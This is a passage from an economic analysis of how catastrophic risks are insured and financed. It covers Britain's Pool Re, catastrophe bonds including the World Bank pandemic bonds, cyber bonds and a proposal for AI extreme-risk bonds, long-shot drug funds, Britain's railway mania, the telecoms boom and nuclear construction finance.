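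Britain has charged a fee for backing terrorism insurance from early on. After an Irish Republican Army bomb wrecked part of the City of London in April 1992, reinsurers stopped covering terrorism. In 1993 insurers and the government set up Pool Re, a mutual that reinsures terrorism losses. Insurers bear a set amount of each loss and pay Pool Re premiums to cover the rest. Rates are higher for property in central London than in the countryside. If Pool Re ran out of money, the Treasury would lend it whatever it needed and recover the loan from later premiums. In return, Pool Re pays the Treasury part of its income, which since 2015 has been about half of its premiums.

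Unlike the American programme, Pool Re has paid claims. It has spent more than £600 million, mostly on IRA bombings in the 1990s, and has never needed the Treasury's money. In quieter years it built up a fund of about £7 billion. Since 2015 it has also bought private reinsurance, more than £2 billion of it in recent years, so losses beyond the fund would now fall on private companies before the taxpayer.

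### Moral hazard and crowding out

The moral hazard that critics of backstops worry about is probably small for space launches. Government coverage starts at losses so large that a company would rarely think about it, and any accident that bad would also destroy the rocket and probably ground the company for months.

Vaccines are a harder case, and the Supreme Court split over them in *Bruesewitz*. Justice Sonia Sotomayor argued in dissent that barring design claims left nobody to ensure that manufacturers improved their vaccines as science advanced. The majority answered that federal regulators and the compensation scheme already gave manufacturers incentives to improve them. The majority's view has some historical support. In the 1990s, American doctors switched to a whooping cough vaccine with fewer side effects, although the law already protected the makers of the old one. But regulators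 had to approve and recommend the new vaccine, and a technology without a strong regulator would lack that pressure.

More precaution against terrorism is not always better for society. The economists Darius Lakdawalla and George Zanjani pointed out in 2005 that when a building's owner adds guards and barriers, terrorists may attack the building next door instead. Some private spending on security therefore moves the danger without reducing it, and subsidised insurance might discourage that spending. The argument does not apply to accidents, because nobody chooses the target.

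The American programme gives owners little financial reason to reduce the risk. After an attack, a farm supplier in Iowa would pay the same percentage surcharge as the owner of a skyscraper in Manhattan. Pool Re at least charges more in regions where bombs are more likely, and it has offered small discounts to businesses that improve their security.

Another objection is that a free or cheap government layer crowds out private insurers. The clearest evidence comes from airlines: most large American carriers bought the FAA's insurance for more than a decade because it cost them much less than private cover. When the FAA stopped selling it in 2014, they turned to private insurers and kept flying. Private insurers had regained the capacity to cover them by then, but the subsidy had been keeping them out of the market.

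The terrorism programme has also shrunk without obvious damage. Between 2003 and 2020, insurers' deductible rose from 7% of premiums to 20%, and the government's share of losses above it fell from 90% to 80%. Over the same period, the proportion of large American companies that bought terrorism cover rose from about a quarter to about 60%, according to the broker Marsh. Insurers could evidently carry more of the risk than Congress first required.

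That does not mean they could carry all of it. The Treasury concluded in 2024 that private reinsurers did not have enough capacity to replace the programme. Supporters also point to the two weeks around New Year 2015 when Congress let the programme lapse. *Crapo Joins Bipartisan Group of Lawmakers to Introduce Legislation* (2026), from Senator Crapo's office, says that exclusions insurers had already filed with regulators took effect automatically and made terrorism cover practically unavailable. BOMA International (2026), which represents building owners, says some borrowers fell into technical default on their loans. Both sources were arguing for renewal, and two weeks is too short to show what a private market would do, particularly when Congress was widely expected to act.

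In a 2004 paper, Jeffrey Brown, David Cummins and two colleagues studied share prices around 13 steps in the Act's passage. Prices mostly fell in the industries the Act was supposed to help, including construction, banking and property. The researchers suggested that the Act might have got in the way of better private solutions. They also suggested that investors had been expecting a more generous rescue after the next attack, and that a formal scheme made one less likely.

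### Whether a state can refuse to pay

That last explanation matters because a government without a formal scheme may still end up paying. Eleven days after September 11, Congress created a fund that eventually paid $7 billion to the injured and the families of the dead, and gave airlines $5 billion in cash. Japan had no plan to pay for an accident as large as Fukushima, and its government had to make one afterwards. When COVID-19 closed businesses in 2020, most had no insurance against it, and Congress provided about $800 billion in loans that it mostly forgave. The economist David Autor and colleagues estimated that only 23% to 34% of that money went to workers who would otherwise have lost their jobs. The government had collected no premiums for this protection and had little time to decide who needed it.

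The United States has partly given up the right to refuse to pay for damage from space launches. Under a 1972 treaty, if a country launches a rocket, or someone else launches one from its territory, that country must pay for the damage the rocket does on the ground in other countries.

But governments sometimes refuse. A bomb in Oklahoma City killed 168 people in 1995, and Congress never created a similar fund for their families. A rescue seems more likely when the loss is very large or threatens an industry the country depends on. A threat to let companies fail is also least believable in those cases, so the companies already have some free protection, and some of the moral hazard that goes with it. Both conditions could be true of advanced AI, and CSIS wants Congress to prepare a backstop for it before one is needed.

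It is hard to sell a voluntary guarantee to companies that already expect the government to cover their largest losses. Suppose an industry has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $20 billion of harm above its private cover. A fair charge for a government guarantee would be $20 million a year. If companies believe there is an 80% chance that the government would pay even without a guarantee, buying one adds only $4 million a year of expected protection, and they will not pay $20 million for it. The government would have to make the charge compulsory, as Congress did with the tax on each dose of childhood vaccine.

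## How catastrophe bonds bring in outside investors

Pension funds, endowments and hedge funds, like governments, can put up far more money than the insurance industry. *Catalysing Cyber Risk Transfer to Capital Markets* (Pain, 2024) put the capital of the world's non-life insurers and reinsurers at $2 trillion to $2.5 trillion, compared with $16.3 trillion in hedge funds, private equity and similar investments. A catastrophe bond lets these investors take on a single insurance risk without buying shares in an insurer. They lend money and lose some or all of it if a defined disaster happens, much as a bottomry lender did when the ship sank.

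Insurers turned to catastrophe bonds after Hurricane Andrew in 1992 and a California earthquake in 1994 left reinsurance scarce. By November 2026, the market exceeded $66 billion, and that year's new bonds had passed $20 billion (Evans, 2026, *Cat bond issuance hits $20bn at fastest pace in 2026*). Nearly all catastrophe bonds cover natural disasters, especially American hurricanes.

### Where the money goes

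Suppose an insurer wants $100 million of protection for three years, covering the part of its total claims from any one hurricane that falls between $500 million and $600 million. The insurer, known as the bond's sponsor, arranges for a special-purpose company to be set up, often in Bermuda, whose only business is this contract. The company holds an insurance licence, because investors who promised to pay the sponsor's claims directly would be selling insurance without a licence. It signs a reinsurance contract with the sponsor, sells $100 million of bonds to investors and puts the proceeds, which serve as collateral, in a separate account of safe, short-term investments.

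Each year the sponsor pays the company a premium, say $10 million. The company passes this on to the investors along with the interest on the collateral, and together these payments are the coupon. If a hurricane costs the sponsor $550 million, the company pays it $50 million from the collateral and the investors lose half their money. At $600 million they lose all of it. If no hurricane costs the sponsor more than $500 million in three years, the investors get their $100 million back.

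The whole limit is in the account from the start, so the sponsor does not have to worry, as insurers in the London spiral did, about whether its reinsurer can pay. The price is also fixed for three years, while most reinsurance lasts one. But the bond usually pays only once, so a sponsor that uses it up in the first year has to find new cover for the other two.

To compare the investors' risk with their reward, suppose that each year there is a 2% chance of a hurricane that costs them all the collateral and no chance of a smaller loss. Suppose also that safe investments earn 4% a year and that any hurricane hits at the end of the year.

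| | No disaster (98%) | Disaster (2%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premium from the sponsor | $10m | $10m | $10m |
| Interest on the collateral | $4m | $4m | $4m |
| Loss of collateral | Nothing | −$100m | −$2m |
| Investors' result | $14m | −$86m | $12m |

The sponsor pays five times the expected loss of $2 million. The investors earn an average of 12% instead of 4%, in return for accepting a 5.9% chance of losing everything over the three years. Much of the price comes from the full collateral. An insurer that held $100 million against this one policy and owed its investors 8% would charge about $9.3 million, by the formula for the cost of capital.

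Investors in hurricane bonds accept less than that because the bonds make their portfolios steadier, since hurricanes rarely coincide with falls in the stock market. The average price of new catastrophe bonds was 2.44 times the expected loss in late 2025, according to *Cyber cat bond "innovation premium" largely eroded* from the trade news site Artemis. At that rate the sponsor would pay about $4.9 million a year. An index of catastrophe bonds returned 7.7% a year from 2002 to early 2026, according to Moneycab's *Markt für Katastrophenanleihen steuert laut Studie auf erneutes Rekordjahr zu*.

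### What releases the collateral

The condition for payment is called the trigger. The hurricane bond above uses the sponsor's own losses, but there are alternatives.

| Trigger | The bond pays when | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor's losses | The sponsor's claims pass a set amount | Payment matches the loss | Slow, and open to dispute over which claims count |
| Industry losses | All insurers' claims together pass a set amount | Investors need not study the sponsor's policies | The sponsor's losses may differ from the industry's |
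| Measured index | A measurement, such as an earthquake's magnitude, passes a threshold | Fast and hard to dispute | Payment may bear little relation to the loss |

The mismatch in the last two rows is called basis risk. Suppose an insurer with 5% of a state's business sponsors a bond that pays when industry losses reach $20 billion, because it expects to lose $1 billion at that point. A $12 billion storm then hits a city where it has 15% of the business. The insurer loses $1.8 billion and receives nothing. If a $25 billion storm had instead hit an area where it had 1%, it would have lost $250 million and collected the bond's full payout.

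A trigger based on the sponsor's losses avoids this, but investors have to understand thousands of policies they did not write. They may also have to leave their money in the account after the bond's term ends, until the sponsor knows what its claims will cost.

### The World Bank's pandemic bonds

In June 2017 the World Bank used a measured trigger to insure the world's poorest countries against epidemics. It sold $320 million of bonds and arranged another $105 million of cover through swaps, private contracts with a similar effect. Donor governments paid the premiums. According to the World Bank (2017), the safer Class A bonds covered flu and coronaviruses and paid 6.5% a year above a benchmark interest rate. Class B covered coronaviruses, Ebola and several other diseases, and paid 11.1% above the benchmark. Investors wanted to buy far more bonds than the bank was selling.

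An Ebola epidemic that began in the Democratic Republic of Congo in 2018 killed more than 2,000 people. The bonds paid nothing because their terms required at least 20 deaths in a second country, and nearly all the deaths were in one. Profit's *World Bank pandemic bonds will funnel $196m to 64 poor countries* (2020) reports that the bonds came under scrutiny as a result. Separate cash from donors, which had no such conditions, supplied $61.4 million for that epidemic and a smaller one before it.

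COVID-19 did meet the conditions, but slowly. According to the World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020), at least 12 weeks had to pass from the start of the outbreak, which ruled out any payment before late March. Countries eligible for the bank's loans had to have at least 250 deaths in total, with 20 or more in each of at least two countries, and their cases had to be growing exponentially. Gulf Times reported that AIR Worldwide, the modelling company that did the calculations, at first found that the growth condition had not been met. In mid-April the company found that cases had been growing fast enough since March 31. The bank allocated the money on April 27, almost four months after the outbreak began, and finished transferring it by the end of September.

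The payout was $195.84 million. Class B investors lost all their principal, while Class A investors lost only 16.67%, the most their terms allowed for a coronavirus. The premiums Class A investors received over three years exceeded this loss, so they made a profit despite the pandemic.

Felix Stein, a researcher at the University of Edinburgh, called the payouts "too expensive, too slow and too small". The complaint about expense is the weakest, at least in hindsight, because donors paid $107.2 million in premiums and the poorest countries received nearly twice that. Three years without a pandemic, however, would have left those countries with nothing. On speed, the World Bank pointed out that they had only 0.62% of the world's reported cases when the bonds paid. But countries that test few people report few cases, and money is most useful for containing a disease before it has spread. The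 size is hard to defend, since the payout averaged only about $3 million for each of the 64 countries.

The World Bank did not renew the cover when it ended in July 2020. The measured trigger had worked as written, but the strict conditions that protected investors from losses in ordinary outbreaks also prevented early payouts.

### Cyber bonds since 2023

The closest precedent for AI is the cyber catastrophe bond. The London insurer Beazley sold the first in January 2023, in a private deal that eventually reached $81.5 million. Big institutions can trade the larger bonds below among themselves. The last column shows what investors receive each year on top of interest.

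| Date | Sponsor | Size | Trigger | Yearly payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2023 | AXIS | $75m | Sponsor's losses | 9.75% |
| Dec 2023 | Chubb | $150m | Sponsor's losses | 9.25% |
| Dec 2023 | Swiss Re | $50m | Industry losses | 12% |
| Dec 2023 | Beazley | $140m | Sponsor's losses | 13% |
| May and Sept 2024 | Beazley | $160m and $210m | Sponsor's losses | About 12% |
| Dec 2025 | Beazley | $300m | Sponsor's losses | 7% to 10.5% |
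| Late 2025 | Chubb | $150m | Losses added up over a year | 5.4 times expected loss |

In 2024, Hannover Re also sold a $13.75 million private bond whose payout depends on how long a major American cloud provider is out of service.

Artemis' *PoleStar Re Ltd. (Series 2026-1)* gives the terms of Beazley's $300 million bond. The riskiest part, Class C, covers 60% of the layer between $500 million and $600 million of claims from one event. It has an expected loss of 2.05% a year and pays investors 10.5%, about 5 times the expected loss and very close to the worked example. Class A covers part of the layer between $1 billion and $1.4 billion. It has an expected loss of 0.82% and pays 7%, about 8.5 times the expected loss. Investors want a return for tying up their money even when a disaster is very unlikely, so insuring the rarest losses costs the most relative to the expected loss.

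Cyber bonds have become cheaper for sponsors. Artemis' *Novelty premium in cyber cat bonds has reduced* reports that, according to the rating agency AM Best, this may be due more to sponsors' openness about their policies and models than to investors getting used to the risk. After the CrowdStrike failure in July 2024, some investors were surprised to learn that the bonds could cover an accident with no attacker, according to Pain, although the losses were probably too small to trigger any of them.

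The market is still small, with $1.235 billion of tradable cyber bonds at the end of 2025, about 2% of all catastrophe bonds. Perhaps 10 to 15 investors bought the early ones, compared with as many as 30 to 40 for a natural-disaster bond. Artemis' *Cyber ILS still an effective alternative capital solution for large-scale, systemic risk* cites the rating agency S&P's view that AXIS and Swiss Re were unlikely to renew, at a time when ordinary reinsurance was plentiful and competitively priced. Beazley sought at least another $200 million in November 2026, according to Artemis' *Beazley returns with $200m target for fifth PoleStar Re cyber catastrophe bond* (2026).

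### Bonds on extreme AI risk

*Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, proposes that frontier developers sponsor catastrophe bonds without going through an insurer. An independent index would score each developer's safety practices, and developers with worse scores would pay a higher coupon. Regulators could require a minimum amount of cover as a condition of a licence.

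The commentary suggests three triggers, and each has a problem familiar from existing bonds. The first is a court award against the developer. This would match payment to liability, but the last lawsuit over Three Mile Island ended 24 years after the accident, and few investors would leave their money in an account that long. The second is a measured event, such as an AI system gaining access on its own to resources above some threshold. The developer would hold most of the evidence of what its system had done, whereas the pandemic bonds could rely on the World Health Organization's figures. The third is total AI losses across the industry, which would avoid arguments over which developer was to blame but give each one less reason to be careful. AI Frontiers also suggests combining the first two, so that a measured event would move the money into escrow and a court would decide whether to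 release it.

The proposal assumes an expected loss of 2% a year, which is a guess, and a coupon of 10% to 14%. The coupon is therefore five to seven times the expected loss, similar to recent cyber bonds. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, they could support $350 million to $500 million of cover. The commentary suggests that cover could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years.

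Even $5 billion would pay for only a twentieth of a $100 billion disaster. Covering all of it would take more money than the catastrophe bond market holds and, at an annual rate of 10%, would cost developers $10 billion a year. Trout and colleagues say catastrophe bonds are expensive because they need a dollar of collateral for every dollar they promise, while an insurer can back many unrelated policies with the same capital. They also note that catastrophe bonds supply only about 0.5% of cyber cover.

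A small market could still be useful if its prices showed how dangerous investors thought AI was, but prices also depend on how much investors want to be paid for bearing risk. A 10% premium might mean that investors see a 2% chance of disaster and want eight percentage points for bearing it, or that they see a 5% chance and want five. In the cyber market, price and modelled risk have moved in opposite directions. Between Beazley's 2024 bonds and its 2025 bond, the average modelled loss rose from 1.15% to 1.39% a year, while the average payment to investors fell from 12.25% to 8.83%. AI Frontiers expects investors to form their own views of the risk, and argues that if bonds failed to sell at plausible prices, the danger might be greater than developers or regulators had assumed. But investors might also simply dislike the trigger or lack permission to buy such bonds.

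Comparing developers would be more informative. If two of them sold bonds on identical terms and investors demanded 10% from one and 14% from the other, the gap would be some evidence that investors thought the first was safer. But part of the coupon would follow the safety index, so that part would reflect the assessors' opinion instead of the investors'.

Developers would also know much more about their systems than either group, so the riskiest developers might be the most eager to sponsor bonds. Audits and disclosure would narrow this gap. Beazley let investors see results from two modelling firms that had studied its detailed records, but Trout and colleagues say the industry still has to build catastrophe models for AI. They conclude that bonds can't replace setting standards and assessing each developer, because investors need both before they can set a price.

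An AI disaster would probably also hurt investors' other holdings. AI Frontiers concedes that AI shares would probably fall sharply at the same time, and suggests that investors could protect themselves by betting against technology stocks. That costs money, and someone else has to take the other side of the bet. Pain cites research showing that earlier cyberattacks had little lasting effect on share prices, but none of them was a catastrophe on this scale.

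Collateral can also fail in a financial crisis. When Lehman Brothers collapsed in 2008, four catastrophe bonds lost the bank's guarantee of their collateral, and some could not repay investors in full. Sponsors have since moved to safer collateral such as government debt, which would probably hold its value if AI shares fell.

If a disaster stopped markets from working or killed much of the population, investors would be no worse off for having bought the bonds, so they would have no reason to ask for a higher coupon to cover that possibility. If they saw a 1% chance of an accident that left the financial system intact and another 1% chance of one that destroyed it, the bonds' price would reflect only the first.

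## How investors and states fund technologies that may fail

Catastrophe bond investors will probably earn a steady income, with a small chance of losing everything, while those who invest in a new technology accept a probable total loss in exchange for a small chance of an enormous gain. Whether technology investors can collect that gain depends on the form of their investment.

Fernandez, Stein and Lo (2012), in *Commercializing Biomedical Research Through Securitization Techniques*, describe a drug that costs $200 million to develop over ten years and has a 5% chance of success. If it succeeds, it earns $2 billion a year for the next ten years, which is worth $12.3 billion in year 10. The average payoff is $614 million, about three times the cost, or a return of 11.9% a year. Shareholders can earn this average because they keep everything a success brings in.

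A lender collects at most the agreed repayment. To average even 5% a year on this project, it would need a promise of $6.5 billion in year 10, an interest rate of about 42%. The repayment would take more than half the value of a successful drug, so the lender would in effect be a part-owner. Such a rate would also drive away borrowers with safer projects, another case of adverse selection.

Lenders usually want collateral they can sell or a guarantee from someone who can pay. Research companies have little to pledge, and outsiders find their science hard to judge. According to *Financing Innovation with Correlated Projects* (Conter and Ion, 2025), drug developers therefore rely mainly on equity, which ties their research to stock market conditions. Sponsors cited lack of funding for 2.2% of the clinical trials they ended early in 2000 and 7.8% in 2023. They were more likely to cite it when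 share prices were volatile or few companies were going public.

### A fund of 150 long shots

*Funding Long Shots* (Hull, Lo and Stein, 2019) defines long shots as projects that need a lot of money, take years to pay anything, usually fail, and pay enormously if they work. Its examples include fusion energy and quantum computing. The paper examines whether a fund holding many long shots could borrow money that no single project could.

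Fernandez and colleagues work out the case of 150 drug projects like the one above, assuming that each succeeds or fails independently.

| | One project | Fund of 150 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $0.2bn | $30bn |
| Average payoff in year 10 | $0.61bn | $92bn |
| Chance of no success at all | 95% | 0.05% |
| Chance of not recovering the cost | 95% | 1.8% |
| Standard deviation of the yearly return | 423% | 34.6% |

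The fund's average return is still 11.9% a year, but it can now borrow. If it sells bonds that require it to pay $24.6 billion in year 10, two successes are enough to repay them. The chance of fewer than two is 0.4%, close to the historical default rate on the safest class of corporate bonds. At the 3.85% interest such bonds paid in early 2012, the fund would raise $16.8 billion from lenders and need only $13.2 billion from shareholders. Fernandez and colleagues put the shareholders' expected return at 21.5% a year, but calculating it the same way as the whole fund's 11.9% gives about 17.8%.

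A government could guarantee these bonds at an expected cost of only about $55 million, because the fund would almost always repay its lenders. But if all 150 drugs succeeded or failed together, the fund would default 95% of the time and the guarantee's expected cost would be $23.3 billion.

Real projects fall between those extremes. Lo (2021), in *Can Financial Economics Cure Cancer?*, calculates the outcomes for a slightly larger bond, which needs three successes to repay $36.9 billion.

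| Correlation between projects | Chance of three or more successes | Chance of default |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.2% | 1.8% |
| 10% | 89.3% | 10.7% |
| 40% | 56.1% | 43.9% |
| 80% | 22.9% | 77.1% |

The average number of successes is 7.5 in every row, but correlation raises both the chance of almost none and the chance of dozens. Lo concludes that nobody could finance the fund with debt at the higher correlations. Even the 10% row may be optimistic, because the chance of success depends on how the model represents correlation. In a beta-binomial model, a standard choice for successes that cluster, a 10% correlation between outcomes leaves only about a 54% chance of at least three successes.

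Shareholders have less reason than lenders to mind correlation between a fund's investments. Liang, Koyluoglu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Picking Winners*, found that correlation between venture capital investments leaves the expected result unchanged but makes very large wins more likely. *Probabilistic Modeling of Venture Capital Portfolio Outliers* (2026) describes how spreading investments across industries makes at least a few big successes more likely but many at once less likely. Shareholders profit from a cluster of successes, while lenders get the same repayment whether the fund has three successes or thirty. A manager who works for the shareholders may therefore load the fund with similar projects at the lenders' expense.

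Many drug companies pursue the same biological targets. Conter and Ion counted 47,546 drugs aimed at only 3,464 targets, or nearly 14 per target, and if a target is useless, every drug aimed at it is likely to fail. Even so, when they drew 20 past drug projects at random, the results varied 70% less than for a single drug, and the chance of no approvals fell from 79% to less than 1%. Portfolios that took all the drugs for one target before moving on to the next did worse in every year that Conter and Ion studied. Pooling evidently works for drugs if the manager spreads the money across targets. It would work much less well for 150 companies that all depended on the same technical approach.

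Lo helped found a company on this principle. BridgeBio develops treatments for rare genetic diseases, which mostly have unrelated causes, and by 2021 it had raised more than $1 billion and had 21 drugs in development. That December, its share price fell about 70% in a day after a disappointing trial of one drug. Most of the company's value had depended on that drug, so it was less diversified than a company with 21 drugs might appear. The drug later succeeded and won approval.

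Cho, Singh and colleagues (2026) propose a $12.5 billion fund in *The Health of Nations Fund*, but report that nobody has yet launched a purely biomedical fund of this kind. The closest example they describe for global health is a $108 million fund from 2013. It combined public, charitable and private money, protected investors against part of their losses, and backed products in late-stage development, which are less likely to fail.

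### Britain's railway mania

Investors have put far larger sums into a single technology during speculative booms, when few of them asked for diversification or collateral. They spent about £180 million on British railways in the decade after 1843 (Odlyzko 2012, *Charles Mackay's own extraordinary popular delusions and the Railway Mania*). Railway construction took 6.7% of Britain's national output at its peak in 1847, according to an estimate cited in *Leveraging the British Railway Mania* (Campbell 2010).

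New railway companies sold their shares on instalments. The buyer of a £20 share might pay a £2 deposit and promise to pay the other £18 when the company called for it. If investors came to value a fully paid share at £22, the partly paid share was worth £4 and the buyer had doubled his money. If they valued it at £18, he had lost his whole deposit and still owed £18. Campbell found that deposits averaged less than 10% of what buyers had agreed to pay. On average, buyers of newly issued shares could have doubled their money on the first day of trading.

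The instalments also kept construction going after investors had lost their enthusiasm. Share prices peaked in the summer of 1845, but construction spending peaked two years later, because shareholders had signed contracts to pay. Some defaulted when their shares were worth less than the next instalments. As the companies called for more instalments, share prices fell further.

By the end of 1849 an index of railway shares had lost 64% of its value. Investors had hoped for dividends of 10% a year, when government bonds paid about 3%, but dividends averaged about 2.8% from 1849 to 1858. Odlyzko (2012), in *The Railway Mania*, argues that investors did badly mainly because the new lines cost more than their promoters had forecast and attracted less traffic. The East Anglian Railway, for example, planned to build 87 miles for £764,400 and take in £93,074 a year, or 12% of the cost. It spent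 £1,247,382 on 68 miles, and in 1855 it took in £46,694, less than 4% of what it had spent, before operating expenses. Many people blamed fraud for the losses, and the most powerful railway promoter, George Hudson, had indeed stolen from his shareholders.

Parliament had authorised about 8,000 miles of new railway line, and companies had built roughly half of it by the early 1850s. That still tripled the size of the network, which the public kept using regardless of the share price.

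### The telecoms boom

A 1996 law opened America's local telephone markets to competition. Over the next five years, companies invested more than $500 billion, much of it borrowed, in fibre-optic cable, switches and wireless networks. In July 2002 Michael Powell, the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, told the Senate that the industry had lost about $2 trillion of market value in two years and owed nearly $1 trillion.

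Global Crossing, which laid cables under the Atlantic and Pacific, had a market value of about $47 billion at its peak. It filed for bankruptcy in January 2002 owing $12.4 billion, and a Singaporean company later bought 61.5% of the reorganised business for $250 million. Lenders to such companies, unlike lenders to a drug developer, had physical networks as collateral. But collateral gives a lender little protection if every borrower in trouble is selling the same thing. Rivals had built along the same routes, so the networks lost most of their resale value just when lenders needed to sell them.

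Most of the fibre carried no traffic when the boom ended. Internet companies later bought or rented it for much less than it had cost to lay.

### Whether bubbles are useful

In *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002), the economist Carlota Perez describes a pattern that has recurred in five technological revolutions since the 1770s. During the first period, installation, investors rush to fund the new technology, bid up prices and pay for more infrastructure than anyone yet needs. After a crash, governments write new rules, established companies take over from speculators, and the technology spreads through the rest of the economy.

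William Janeway, a venture capitalist and economist, argues in *Doing Capitalism in the Innovation Economy* (2012) that nobody can know in advance which uses of a new technology will be profitable, so people have to try many of them, and most will fail. Investors who insisted on a reliable forecast of profits would fund too few attempts. In a bubble, investors fund more of them because they can profit by selling to someone more optimistic, even if the project never makes money. Janeway thinks bubbles do the most good when they fund lasting assets and shareholders bear the losses, and the most harm when banks have lent the money, because the banks' losses cut off credit to everyone else.

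British history provides some support for both writers, but it also shows how much the result can vary. The sums below come from Odlyzko.

| British boom | Sum invested | What investors got | What was left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1820s, mostly Latin American mines and loans | £43m | An almost complete loss, in the public's view | Little of use in Britain |
| Mid-1830s, railways | £70m | More than government bonds paid | The first main lines |
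| 1840s, railways | £180m | Dividends of about 2.8% | A network three times as large |

The 1830s boom was as speculative as the others, and its profits persuaded many people to invest in the next one. A theory based on railways and fibre leaves out booms like that of the 1820s, whose investors took similar risks but left far less behind.

Even useful infrastructure may have cost more than it needed to. The economic historian Mark Casson designed an alternative British railway network and estimated that about 13,000 miles of track could have provided the same service as the 20,000 that companies built. Rival promoters had duplicated one another's routes because nobody planned the system as a whole. It is less clear whether a slower, better-planned programme would have raised the money.

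A crash can also make the next project harder to fund. By 1860 Britain's economy was growing and towns wanted more lines, but, as *Railway mania of the 1860s* puts it, "Nobody wanted to invest in railways." Almost no one would buy ordinary railway shares after the losses of the 1840s, so the companies had to find other ways to raise money before another boom could begin.

### A boom and crash without foolish investors

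Perez and Janeway assume that investors get carried away. Ľuboš Pástor and Pietro Veronesi's *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (2009) presents a model in which share prices rise and then crash even though every investor is rational.

At first only a few small companies use the new technology, and nobody knows how productive it is. If it fails, the rest of the economy is hardly affected, so investors can diversify away the risk and do not demand a high return. As good results come in, expected profits and share prices rise. But the same results make it more likely that the whole economy will adopt the technology. Everyone's income would then depend on it, so investors could no longer diversify away the risk. They start to demand a higher return, which lowers the price they will pay for shares.

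Suppose investors expect a company to be worth $100 in ten years and, given the risk, require a return of 6% a year. They will pay about $56 today. Good news then raises the expected value to $120, but it also makes large-scale adoption likely enough that investors require 12% a year. They will now pay about $39, so the good news has lowered the price by 31%.

The pattern looks like a bubble only in hindsight, because researchers study technologies that the economy did adopt, and in those cases the required return must have risen at some point. Investors at the time could not have known that the technologies would be adopted, so they could not have profited by betting on a crash.

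Pástor and Veronesi found patterns consistent with their model in American railroad shares before the Civil War and internet shares around 2000. British railway shares fit the model less well. Campbell and Turner (2010), in *'The Greatest Bubble in History'*, built a daily index of share prices from 1843 to 1850 and found little evidence that the prospect of mass adoption explained the rise and fall. That does not prove that investors were irrational, and in a separate paper Campbell compared railways with other companies and concluded that a bubble did not cause the price movements. But even investors who priced shares sensibly on the forecasts they had would have lost money if, as Odlyzko shows, those forecasts were badly wrong.

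### How states carry construction risk

Neither equity nor ordinary debt suits a nuclear plant. It can cost tens of billions of dollars and take more than a decade to build, and it is worth almost nothing until it is finished. Investors therefore take a large risk, but the plant can never return sixty times its cost, as a drug can, because it sells electricity at much the same price as other producers.

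Most of the extra risk comes from delay. Suppose a plant costs $1 billion a year for ten years. If investors want 9% a year, the company owes them $15.2 billion by the time the plant opens. If the state makes the investment safe enough for them to accept 4%, the company owes $12 billion. A five-year delay at 9%, even with no further spending, would raise the debt from $15.2 billion to $23.4 billion.

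A government loan guarantee lowers a company's interest rate because the government promises to repay lenders if the company can't. The US government guaranteed about $12 billion of loans for two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, which Georgia Power and its partners expected to cost about $14 billion. A state law also let Georgia Power charge customers for the cost of financing the reactors during construction. This slowed the growth of the debt, but customers started paying for the reactors years before they received any power from them.

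Georgia Power thought it had passed much of the construction risk to the reactors' designer, Westinghouse, through a largely fixed-price contract. Westinghouse went bankrupt in 2017, and its parent company, Toshiba, paid the owners $3.7 billion to settle its guarantees. The reactors opened about seven years late, in 2023 and 2024, at a total cost of about $35 billion. Regulators let Georgia Power recover nearly $7.6 billion of its construction costs from customers, and its shareholders absorbed about $2.6 billion. In neighbouring South Carolina, utilities gave up on two reactors of the same design in 2017 after spending about $9 billion, of which customers had already paid about $2 billion.

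Lenders can also misjudge how firm a guarantee is. In the 1970s the Washington Public Power Supply System, a group of public utilities, borrowed to build five reactors. The Bonneville Power Administration, a federal agency, backed the bonds for the first three. For the other two, 88 local utilities promised to pay even if the reactors were never finished. Costs rose from about $4 billion to $24 billion, and in 1982 the group cancelled the last two. The state's supreme court then ruled that many of the local utilities had no legal power to make that promise. In 1983 the group defaulted on $2.25 billion of bonds, then the largest municipal default in American history. Only one of the five reactors opened, but holders of the federally backed bonds were paid in full.

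Britain has tried both a price contract and a charge during construction. At Hinkley Point C, the government guaranteed the owners £92.50 for each megawatt-hour, in 2012 prices, for 35 years. If the market price is £60, electricity customers make up the other £32.50, and if it is £120, the owners pay back £27.50. The owners receive nothing under the contract until the plant runs. The French company EDF and its Chinese partner carried the construction risk. By 2024, EDF had raised its estimate of the cost from £18 billion to between £31 billion and £35 billion, in 2015 prices.

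Investors would not accept those terms again for Sizewell C, a near copy that the government approved in July 2025 at an estimated £38 billion in 2024 prices. Households pay about £1 a month toward the project during construction. The government is the largest shareholder, with 44.9%, and a state fund is lending most of the money. Customers and shareholders share moderate overruns. If the cost passes roughly £48 billion, private investors do not have to put in more. The government then decides whether to pay for the rest or cancel the project and compensate them.

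The state can usually borrow more cheaply than a private company, but part of the saving comes from moving risk to people who did not choose it. A lender who charged 9% was charging for possible delays and overruns. Under Sizewell's arrangement, households and taxpayers bear many of the same risks but receive no interest. The arrangement also gives the builder less reason to control costs, so regulators make shareholders pay part of the overruns.

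### The losses that investors leave out

All of these arrangements deal with the risk that investors will lose their money. If a company harms outsiders, limited liability caps its investors' losses at what the company is worth.

Suppose each of the 150 drug-like projects also has a 1% chance of causing a $100 billion disaster, and that only projects that would have failed anyway cause one. The expected harm from each project is $1 billion, more than its average payoff of $614 million, so society would be better off without it. But shareholders lose $200 million on a failed project whether or not it causes a disaster, so their expected return is still 11.9% a year.

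A lender has more reason than a shareholder to worry about disasters, since it gains nothing from extra risk and loses its money if the company fails. Collateral weakens that concern because the lender is repaid before the victims of an accident. If a company has pledged its $10 billion of assets against an $8 billion loan, the lender takes its $8 billion first and the victims share the remaining $2 billion. A state guarantee weakens the lender's concern further, because the lender gets its money back whatever happens to the company.

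Diversification protects the investors but not the public. If the fund holds each project in a separate company, the other 149 don't have to pay for a disaster at one of them. If the projects' outcomes are independent, the fund has a 98% chance of recovering its $30 billion, but there is a 78% chance that at least one of its companies causes a $100 billion disaster.

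## When insurers make a technology safer

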